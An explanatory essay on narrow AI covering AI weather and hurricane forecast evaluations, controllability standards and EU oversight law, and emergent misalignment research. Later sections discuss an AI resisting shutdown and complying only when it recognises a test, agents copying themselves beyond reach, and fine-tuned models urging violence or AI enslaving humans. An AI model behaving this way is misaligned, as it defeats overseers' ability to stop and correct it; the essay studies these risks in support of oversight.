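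AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicts the weather six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. DeepMind's GenCast predicts 12 hours ahead from the two latest weather states, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps. Small errors can grow from one step to the next.

*AIFS* (2024) acknowledges that the estimate of present conditions still comes from the physics-based system in most cases. ERA5 is also partly the product of a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between observations. AI has therefore taken over the step from present conditions to the forecast, but it still depends on physics-based models for training data and usually for a starting point. Researchers have begun to build models that work directly from observations.

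A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so forecasters run a model many times with small variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs put tomorrow's temperature in Madrid above 35°C, the forecast probability is 30%. With a physics-based model, the runs start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. GenCast, a neural network, produces different runs by starting each step from random noise and gradually refining it into a plausible next state. People can later check the probabilities against what happened. If events given a 30% chance occurred about 30% of the time, the forecasts are well calibrated.

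Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) compared the weather model GenCast with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, which they considered the best in operation. GenCast did better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, such as the temperature at a certain height a certain number of days ahead. It can produce a 15-day forecast in 8 minutes.

AIFS entered operational use on 25 February 2025 and now runs alongside the physics-based system. Its developers report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) that it is more accurate for the vast majority of variables and lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). An ensemble version with 51 members followed in July. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), an article on weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, reports that AIFS is about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems at making forecasts, not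 counting the energy used to train the network.

The centre has since extended the model to the ocean surface. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), the model's forecasts of wave height several days ahead had errors about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based wave model. This means it could forecast wave height about one day further ahead than the physics-based model with the same accuracy.

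### Hurricanes

DeepMind and the European centre were judging their own models in those comparisons. The US National Hurricane Center provides an outside check on hurricane forecasts. After each season, it compares its official forecasts, and those of the models its forecasters consult, with a careful reconstruction of each storm's path and strength.

The center first used AI weather models in its operations during the 2025 season. Its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) includes DeepMind's hurricane model. The table compares the model's performance with that of the official forecasts.

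| 2025 season | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Track | DeepMind slightly better up to 3 days ahead | DeepMind better from 2 to 5 days ahead |
| Strength | Official forecast better at 12 hours and 4 days, otherwise about equal | Official forecast among the best throughout; DeepMind the best single model only up to 2 days ahead |

The official forecasts are a demanding comparison because forecasters write them after looking at many models, which in 2025 included DeepMind's. In the Atlantic that year, the average official track error was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days, lower than the previous five-year average at every lead time. The comparison leaves out the first two storms of the season in the Atlantic and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

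Official figures on forecast errors in 2026 will probably come out next spring, since those for 2025 came out on 30 March 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, gives unofficial figures up to 6 September, calculated by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. The track errors of DeepMind's model were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecast at five days. Its strength forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects for their biases did best. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that the Atlantic had only one hurricane all season.

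Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is from one update to the next, which matters to officials deciding whether to order an evacuation. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the most accurate track overall, but its successive forecasts jumped back and forth. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness because officials find it hard to plan around a forecast that changes every six hours.

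Not all AI models forecast hurricanes well, either. In 2025, according to Local 10, the European centre's AI model predicted tracks well but predicted strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. In August 2026, the centre introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to about a third of its original size when applied to the 2025 storms, though so far only for the single-run version of the model.

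### Record-breaking weather

If an AI model makes storms too weak, one likely reason is its training. Developers often score a network by its squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily. Suppose that tomorrow's high in some city will be either 34°C or 40°C, with equal probability, and that the record is 38°C. A forecast of 40 will be exactly right half the time and 6 degrees off the other half, for an average squared error of 18. A forecast of 37 will always be 3 degrees off, for a squared error of 9. The network therefore learns to predict 37, which gives no warning of a record that has an even chance of happening.

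Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; first posted in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). They counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything from 1979 to 2017 for that place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, because a heatwave covers many points on the map and lasts for many hours. They compared HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model, with three AI models that each make a single forecast.

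Most of the AI models forecast 2020's weather more accurately overall than the physics-based HRES, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and made the ones they did forecast too mild, and their errors grew the further the weather went beyond the old record. Zhang and colleagues think the AI models struggle to forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data, whereas the laws of physics still hold in unprecedented conditions. This is a case of distribution shift, which a warming climate makes more common. The researchers advise weather services to keep running both kinds of model.

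Scoring forecasts only on the days when a record fell ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other tests, including some that counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. Zhang then joined a new analysis, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2022 and gives rates of misses and false alarms. For every 1,000 cases of record heat, those rates work out as follows.

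| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora (AI) | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |

HRES caught the most records, but nearly two in three of its warnings were false. Aurora missed almost three-quarters of the records, but when it forecast one, it was usually right. The better choice depends on the user. A city that only has to open some cooled public buildings would rather have false alarms than missed records, while a company that has to shut down a factory might not.

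HRES ranked first on the measure that ignores false alarms, but generally last at longer lead times on one that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues concluded that the models had roughly the same amount of information about coming records and differed mainly in how readily they forecast one. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had corrected for this difference statistically and found GraphCast ahead of HRES for every kind of record it considered. However, that correction used the actual outcomes, so it shows how good the forecasts could be, not how good they were when issued.

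Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty, because each run can be extreme even when the average is not. In the example above, about half the runs would show 40°C, and the forecast would correctly give a 50% chance of a record. Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke said in Physics World (2026) that they suspected AI ensembles would have similar trouble going beyond their training data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) have since tested this for heat over land in 2022. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* compares GenCast and WeatherNext 2, a newer DeepMind model, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble.

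When a heat record was broken, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based forecast runs in 39–45% of cases, depending on the lead time. For the AI ensembles, the temperature exceeded every run in 11–21% of cases with GenCast and 9–17% with WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than in any of the physics-based runs made just 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave a reasonable probability to a temperature that high.

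Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score, which does count false alarms. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast therefore scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble, and GenCast scored 21% better. Records also occurred about as often as the AI ensembles predicted, but 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted.

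Weather services usually correct their physics-based forecasts before publishing them. A standard correction reduced the share of records that exceeded every forecast run to 9–16%, as low as for the AI models. But the corrected forecasts overestimated the chance of records, and their Brier score was still worse than that of the AI models.

The AI models' lead was less clear when the researchers used ERA5 as the reference, because ERA5 often differs from the centre's operational data on where a record fell. The AI models did better again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Half of the station records were above every AI run, while 62–63% were above every run of the physics-based ensemble.

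For record heat, the better evidence now favours AI, as long as forecasters use an ensemble. That evidence covers one year and only temperature, which is among the easiest variables to test because it varies smoothly and provides many cases. Nobody has yet tested AI ensembles as thoroughly on record rainfall or the most violent storms, which may be too rare to give a clear answer.

### Which problems suit narrow AI

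Large archives of data already existed for both protein structure and weather. AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory work, as Rothman points out, and the weather models depended on records that go back to 1979. Most of these data were collected long before anyone planned to train a neural network on them, and collecting a comparable archive for a new problem would be very expensive.

Both problems also have a clear measure of error. Developers can calculate how far a predicted atom is from its true position, or how many degrees a forecast was off, and train the network to reduce that number. The dispute about records shows that the choice of measure still matters, since squared error is clear but discourages a network from forecasting extremes. The American program that chose patients for extra care used medical cost, which was also clear but was the wrong measure.

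The third thing they share is that people can soon check the output against real outcomes. CASP's organisers compare predictions with new measurements, and forecasters can compare every forecast with the actual weather within days. Nobody had set up such a check for Epic's sepsis model when hundreds of hospitals began to use it. An outside check also helps people keep control of a tool, because they can find out that it has stopped working without understanding how it works.

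Many scientific problems lack at least one of these.

| Problem | Data | Measure of error | Time until an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a stable protein | Many measured structures | Distance between atoms | Months or years, in a laboratory |
| Temperature three days ahead | Decades of records worldwide | Degrees | Three days |
| Shapes of a protein that moves | Far fewer measurements | Harder to define, as there is no single right answer | Months or years |
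| Effect of a new drug on patients | No patients until trials begin | Clear for some diseases, such as lung capacity in fibrosis | Years |
| Climate at the end of the century | No past period quite like it | Degrees | Decades |
| Which hypothesis to pursue | Few comparable cases | None that scientists agree on | Unclear |

Time is the main obstacle to predicting drug trial results and climate. A network would need many drug trials to learn from, but each one takes years and may involve only a few dozen patients. Climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to find out which model was right, so they need reasons to trust a model in conditions that have never occurred. Known physical laws are a better reason than a good record on past weather. Economic and political forecasting faces further difficulties because history runs only once and a forecast that people believe can change what happens.

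Choosing a hypothesis is a different sort of problem because there is no obvious way to score the answer. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape correctly without explaining why the chain folds that way. People also had to decide that the shape was worth predicting and turn the question into a contest with sequences as input and coordinates as output.

Researchers can sometimes separate out a part of a hard problem that suits narrow AI. For example, nobody has the data to train a network that reliably predicts whether a drug will help people with lung fibrosis, but Insilico's software could propose molecules to block a particular protein, and chemists could then test them in the laboratory. People still have to choose which part to separate out and find out by slower means whether the AI's work helped. General-purpose models, which have begun to produce research results of their own, may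 be able to do both.

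## What it means for an AI system to be controllable

Supporters of narrow AI say that people can keep such tools under control, but they don't all mean the same thing by control. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, gives a practical definition. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, wrote it for anyone who develops or uses an AI system.

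### The two conditions

Controllability, in this specification, is the property of a system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The controller may be an authorised person or something else outside the system, such as a monitoring program. ISO/IEC name two conditions for a controllable system:

1. The system can show its state to the controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
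2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A state is a stage of operation, such as starting up, running or paused. An oven with a broken temperature display fails the first condition, and an oven with a jammed dial fails the second.

The specification also gives names to the parts of the process:

- A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. It may be a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals.
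- A span of control is the set of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose.
- A transfer of control is a change of controller. One controller releases the control points and another takes them over, which does not in itself change what the system is doing.
- The cost of control is the time, energy and other resources that a control uses up, together with its side effects.
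- A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state that people are unsure about.
- An out of control state is an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or carry out instructions. The cause may be as ordinary as a lost connection, a fault or a shortage of computing resources.

A system can be safe without working properly, and it can be unsafe even when it does exactly what its designers specified. As an example of the first, ISO/IEC describe an AI system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The system has failed, but it isn't necessarily in an unsafe state. The applicant might object that the refusal is an unwanted consequence, and the definition doesn't settle whose wishes count. The system's designers have to decide that before they can identify its safe states.

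### A hospital alarm and a software agent

Suppose a hospital ward uses a model that reads each patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood tests, estimates the risk that the patient will soon get much worse, and alerts a nurse if the risk passes a threshold. Suppose the hospital's office also uses a software agent with internet access to organise a conference. The agent compares venues, emails speakers, pays deposits and starts small programs on rented computers to collect the replies.

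| | Alarm model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Latest readings, risk scores and threshold | Its instructions and notes, messages sent, payments made, programs running elsewhere |
| Control points | Power switch, threshold setting, mute button | Stop button, list of permitted tools, payment card, email account, every rented computer |
| Span of control for a full stop | The power switch | All of the above |
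| Transfer of control | A nurse hands over at the end of a shift | The office worker hands over to a technician, who must first find out what is under way |
| Cost of control | Nurses check patients more often | Lost deposits, confused speakers, work to undo |
| Safe state | Off, with staff aware of it and checking patients | Stopped, with no task half done and nothing still running |
| Out of control state | The model ignores the controls on the screen, and staff have to pull the plug | The agent is running on a computer that nobody at the hospital can reach |

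The ward staff can see most of what they need on one screen. They may not know why the model gives a patient a high score, but they can tell whether it is running, what readings it last received and what score it produced from them. The agent's state is scattered across several companies' computers. A log can list the emails it sent but not what the recipients did next, and the programs it started have states of their own. Events may also move too fast for a person to follow. ISO/IEC recommend that a state last long enough for people to test it and act on it, but an agent can choose a venue and pay for it within a second or two.

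Stopping the agent is harder still. The alerts stop when a nurse switches off the alarm model, but by the time the office worker presses the agent's stop button, the emails have gone out, the deposits have left the account, and the programs on the rented computers may keep running. ISO/IEC warn that people can't always reverse the side effects of changing a system's state, and mention manufacturing as a field where this matters.

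The stop may also come at a bad moment, such as after the agent has cancelled one hotel and before it has booked another. Programmers protect databases from this problem with atomic operations, which happen either completely or not at all. An agent dealing with two unconnected hotels usually can't combine the cancellation and the booking into one such operation. An engineer could let the agent finish the booking before it stops, but then it would keep acting after someone had told it to stop.

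Switching off even the alarm model can put patients at risk. If the nurses rely on it and don't know it is off, they may miss a patient who is getting worse. The hospital therefore needs a visible notice when the model is off and enough staff who can still check patients without it. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this skill may fade.

ISO/IEC also acknowledge that nobody can determine all the possible outputs of a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) in advance, so it may always have states that its designers haven't identified. This is less of a problem for the alarm model, which outputs a single score from 0 to 100. The hospital can't foresee every score, but it can decide beforehand how staff will respond to each one. It can't do this for every message or command that the agent might produce.

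### Stricter definitions

The two conditions don't state how often the system must obey, or for how long. An agent that stops when told to and starts again a minute later has accepted an instruction and changed its state, but few people would call it controllable. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, ask for more. They want a system that people can reliably stop, overrule, redirect or restrict while it is running, and that otherwise does its ordinary work as well as before. Without that last clause, an agent that refused every task would count as perfectly controllable. They list five requirements:

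- Authority means that a control signal of higher priority overrides the task.
- Interruptibility means that people can stop an unsafe course of action in time.
- Runtime enforceability means that the control is binding while the system is in use, and isn't just something that training encouraged.
- Persistence means that the system doesn't soon forget the control or find a way round it. This is a property of the restriction, and has nothing to do with a persistent goal, which is an aim that a system carries from one use to the next.
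- Auditability means that people can inspect how the system handled a control.

The alarm model gets most of these from its wiring. A power switch overrides whatever the model is calculating, works at once, and stays off until somebody turns it back on. The hospital only has to add a record of who used the switch and when.

An agent built on a language model often receives its restrictions in the same stream of text as its task and the web pages it reads. If a user tells it to send no more emails, the model has to give that sentence more weight than everything else it has read, and keep doing so for hundreds of steps. When Li and colleagues tested agents, existing safeguards made them somewhat safer but often failed to keep them stopped or within a restriction.

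Li and colleagues propose a separate layer of software between the model and its tools. The model could only ask for an email to be sent, and the layer would send it or refuse. This would make the agent more like the alarm model, because the restriction would no longer depend on how the model interprets a sentence. The layer would still have to recognise a forbidden action in all its forms. For example, an agent that can't send emails might submit the same message through a web form. Li and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution.

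Yampolskiy wants the strictest limits on AI and has the most demanding idea of control. According to Viet Nam News, he told the forum in Seoul that real control of advanced AI requires people to be able to explain how a system works and predict its specific actions as well as its general behaviour. He also wants developers to prove that a product meets certain safety guarantees "under all circumstances".

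Very simple programs can meet this standard. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe and doesn't learn. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a programmer could check what the program does in every one. The alarm model is narrow too, but if it takes 20 measurements with 100 possible values each, there are 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, too many for anyone to check. Nor could a doctor use the network's numbers to explain its scores in medical terms.

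Yampolskiy's demand for specific predictions makes more sense for a system's actions than for its answers. If it covered answers too, it would rule out tools that he recommends, such as those for protein folding, since people use AlphaFold to find protein shapes they can't already predict. AlphaFold, like Aguirre's chess program, stays within its task even when nobody can foresee its output.

ISO/IEC think controllability can be important precisely for systems that people can't fully explain or verify, since a switch lets people deal with behaviour they didn't foresee. That is reasonable, but a switch only helps people who know when to use it, and the hospitals that ran Epic's sepsis model didn't know when to use one.

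Aguirre would accept some uncertainty if developers quantified it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he says people should be closely involved in what a system does and shouldn't hand over important decisions to it. To the extent that a system acts by itself, he wants its developers to guarantee the limits of what it will do, estimate the probability that the guarantee fails, and give a reason to believe that estimate. The conference agent's developers might claim, for example, that its stop button fails at most once in 10,000 uses.

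### How many tests a guarantee takes

A long series of tests can give a developer reason to believe such a number. If the stop fails once in 10,000 times on average, each test has a 0.9999 chance of success, and the chance that *n* tests in a row all succeed is 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>, or 37% for 10,000 tests. A developer who has run 10,000 tests without a failure therefore can't conclude much, because a stop with a slightly higher failure rate would often pass too.

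If the stop fails once in 10,000 times or more often, the chance of it passing 30,000 tests in a row is just under 5% at most. A developer whose system passes them all can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The exact minimum is 29,956 tests. A rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the failure rate, so a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests and a claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one test fails, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in all to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

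At one test a minute, around the clock, 30,000 tests take three weeks. That is manageable for the alarm model. But a stop is most likely to cause trouble when an agent is deep in a complicated task. If each test must begin with an hour of work, 30,000 tests take over three years on one machine, or about a month on 40 machines. For a product in wide use, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. If people stop a million copies of an agent every day, about 100 stops will fail daily.

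The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the developer tests the stop on computers with a good connection and plenty of spare capacity, where it always works. In real use, 1% of stops happen when the servers are overloaded, and half of those fail. The true failure rate is then 1 in 200, which is 50 times the claimed rate, and another 30,000 tests on the same computers would not reveal it. This mismatch is a kind of distribution shift, and it is especially likely with a stop button because people tend to press one when something has gone wrong.

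Developers can partly deal with this by also testing under whatever bad conditions they can think of. They also have to start counting again when they change the system, since 30,000 tests of last month's model provide little evidence about how a new one will behave.

If a system can recognise a test, its behaviour there is no longer reliable evidence of how it will behave in real use, and more realistic test conditions may not fix this. Suppose the test tasks all use invented company names, and during training the model received a high score whenever it stopped promptly in such a task. It may have learned to stop when it sees an invented name, rather than whenever someone tells it to. The developer would record 30,000 successes and learn nothing about how the model responds when the company is real. This can happen without any intention to deceive. But a system that pursues a goal might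 also have a reason to resist being stopped, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. If it could tell tests from real use, it could comply only in the tests.

Whether a model can recognise a test doesn't matter if the stop works without the model's cooperation. The alarm model's power switch cuts the current whatever the network has calculated. A switch on the computer an agent runs on does the same, as long as the agent can't disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. Tests are therefore much better evidence that a stop will work if it acts from outside the model than if the model has to obey it.

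Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can give stronger assurance than tests. An engineer would build a program with a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down, and then prove that the property holds for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Programmers can already do this for simple properties of quite short programs. Aguirre expects AI to make such proofs possible for much longer programs, perhaps including AI systems themselves, and calls the plan "very ambitious".

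A more modest version would leave the neural network alone and prove something about the ordinary software around it. An engineer might prove that the agent's payment layer never lets through more than £500 a day. The proof wouldn't show that the agent spent the money sensibly, but the limit would hold whatever the model did, as long as every payment went through that layer and the computer worked as the proof assumed.

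### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, its published text of the rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. The rule covers only high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both, and they must suit the system's risks, its setting and its level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

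- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

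These duties cover both of ISO/IEC's conditions, since people must be able to see what the system is doing and to change it. The duty to stay aware of over-reliance concerns the person rather than the machine, because a user may never use even an excellent override button. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could reject wrong suggestions but often accepted them. Article 14 doesn't go as far as Yampolskiy or Aguirre. It requires people to understand a system's relevant abilities and limits but not to predict each action, and it sets no maximum failure rate for the stop button.

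None of this is binding yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect shortly before then and postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the later date also applies to medical devices, so it would probably apply to the hospital alarm.

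Article 14 might not apply to the conference agent, even though the agent is harder to observe and stop, because organising a conference is not obviously a high-risk use. Engineers are still working out what compliance involves. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

### Control and alignment

Control is easy to confuse with alignment, but a developer could achieve either without the other. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, defines alignment as creating or modifying an AI system so that it meets the intended behaviour, goals and values. It defines control as monitoring an existing system and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired.

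An agent under perfect control can still do harm. If a criminal tells it to send 10,000 fraudulent emails, and it sends them, reports its progress accurately and stops when he asks, it meets both of ISO/IEC's conditions. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control as the ability to influence a system to produce the outcomes the controller wants, and adds that this isn't enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices. ISO/IEC require the controller to be authorised, which would exclude a criminal who broke into the system but not one who bought it.

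The opposite failure is a system with good aims that doesn't obey. Suppose the hospital's alarm can't be muted while its model rates a patient as in danger, because the designers wanted to protect patients from careless staff. If a loose sensor makes the model rate a healthy patient as dying, the nurse can't silence the alarm. The alarm may often be right to keep sounding. But from the outside, a refusal based on good judgment looks the same as one based on a mistake, and the nurse needs the mute button most when the model is wrong.

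Yampolskiy uses a driverless car to show how the two can pull apart. The passenger says "Please stop the car!", and he describes four ways in which the car might respond:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop |
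| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

Further down the table, the car relies more on its own judgment of what is good for the passenger and less on what the passenger said. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety. If they keep control, they may give foolish or malicious orders, and if they hand it over, they depend on the machine's decisions.

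That conclusion is too strong for ordinary machines. Yampolskiy deliberately focuses his paper on the worst case, a self-improving superintelligence, and leaves easier cases for later. A car that takes ten seconds to reach the hard shoulder before stopping is still under the passenger's control in any useful sense, and it is safer than one that brakes in the fast lane. It also meets Article 14's requirement that a stop button halt the system in a safe state. Passengers can still give bad orders, but societies already handle misuse of cars and chainsaws by licensing some users and punishing those who cause harm.

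A narrow tool's alignment depends largely on whether its developers scored it on the right thing in training. The developers of an American program that chose patients for extra care scored it on costs rather than illness. Hospitals could have switched the program off at any time, but that control did not correct the developers' choice.

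## What a narrow task limits and what it does not

A mammogram program can only produce a score and some marks on an image, so it can't email a patient, however badly its developers trained it. Limits like this are a large part of the case that narrow AI is safe. But the program can still miss a cancer, and many products that companies call specialised contain a general model, which has no such limit.

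### How a narrow task can make a system safer

A narrow task can help in at least four ways:

- The output space, meaning the set of all outputs that the system can produce, is fixed. A protein model outputs the positions of atoms and some confidence scores, so the worst it can do is give a wrong shape.
- The training data come from one domain. A network that has only ever received X-rays has had no chance to learn how to write malware.
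- Developers can measure the error, so they can find out when the system gets worse.
- The system probably has no model of itself or of the people who run it. Training strengthens whatever improves the score, and knowledge of the hospital's staff does little to help a network find tumours. A system that knows nothing about its operators can't plan to deceive them.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest in *On the creation of narrow AI* that researchers may find it easier to understand what happens inside a narrow system and to verify its properties. They also suggest that a collection of narrow tools may be less likely to escape human control, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate by itself in the world.

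The fixed output space is the most dependable of these, because an engineer can confirm it by reading the code. It is harder to establish what a network has learned about people. If developers train a mammogram network on radiologists' past decisions rather than on biopsy results, it will learn something about radiologists, including their mistakes. A program that ranks social media posts is narrow and outputs only an order, but it learns a great deal about its users because its score depends on what keeps them watching.

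The table separates harms that a model can't cause, harms that are only unlikely, and harms that depend on the people who use it.

| | Protein-shape model | Mammogram model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Sending a message, moving money, copying itself to another computer | The same, and also ordering a biopsy |
| Unlikely | A confident but wrong shape, which costs chemists months of work | A low score for an obvious cancer, or scores that are too low for one group of women |
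| Up to the user | Helping someone to study a toxin | Helping an insurer to refuse cover |

The top row holds only if the surrounding software just displays the output. A system's affordances are the actions it can take in the world, and engineers can add to them without changing the model. If a hospital set its booking system to cancel a woman's next appointment whenever her mammogram score was low, one wrong score could cancel it with nobody involved.

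### Three things called narrow

A narrow-trained model, such as AlphaFold or an AI weather model, has learned from only one domain. A fine-tuned general model is a language model trained on a vast range of text and then trained further on one kind of task, such as answering tax questions. A restricted product uses a general model unchanged but limits it with instructions and filters, as when an airline tells a chatbot to discuss only flights. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is another example.

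| | What keeps it to its task | What may happen if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-trained model | It has no other abilities | A bad answer to the same sort of question |
| Fine-tuned general model | Extra training, which usually leaves the other abilities in place | Bad behaviour on any subject |
| Restricted product | Instructions and filters | The user gets the whole general model |

The four advantages apply mainly to the narrow-trained model. A tax assistant built on a language model outputs text, which can express nearly anything, and the underlying model was trained on text about computer security, persuasion and AI itself.

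Michaud and colleagues observe that most models for a single domain are now fine-tuned general ones. This is convenient for developers, who can use one general model for many products. A deeper reason may be that some narrow skills are hard to learn alone. The researchers trained small networks to tell whether certain positions in a string of 64 random ones and zeros held an odd or even number of ones. Four easy tasks each depended on a different 4 positions, and the hard task depended on all 16. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task when the training data also included the easy ones, compared with none of 40 when it contained only the hard task.

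Those networks could probably build the hard answer from the four easy ones. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and don't claim that most real tasks resemble it. They point out that driverless cars don't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

A developer could also train a broad model and then prune it, removing the parts that a narrow task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of puzzles. They removed the neurons that mattered least for one family, but a little retraining often brought back some skill at the other. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied between networks. Extra training that penalised unnecessary connections separated the skills better. The networks were tiny, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a developer can cleanly remove everything unrelated to tax from a large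 language model.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a general model to do one narrow task badly could change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the models then recommended violence or fraud to a user who wanted to make money fast, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found this effect by accident and called it emergent misalignment.

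The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small set of open questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) reports that the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, with rates of up to about 50% for newer models.

The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause:

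- Training on the same requests with secure code as the answers produced no misalignment.
- Training on the same insecure code produced none either, if the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.
- Training on only 500 different examples had little effect.
- A "jailbroken" model, which complies with harmful requests, behaved differently. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet it gave worse answers to several sets of harmless questions.

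So neither fine-tuning nor insecure code was enough by itself to cause the effect, and the training hadn't simply taught the model to stop refusing. Betley and colleagues suspected that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. An assistant looks malicious if it slips a security flaw into a customer's program, but not if it supplies a teacher with a flawed example.

The effect also occurs outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any one of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. When someone said they needed money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors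 caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training data. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only once three-quarters of the examples were bad. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records is unlikely to have dangerous errors in a quarter of them by accident, though somebody might plant errors. The damage also looked easy to repair, as 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%.

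Later work casts some doubt on such repairs. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment with risky financial advice and at first reversed it with just 40 safe examples. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared.

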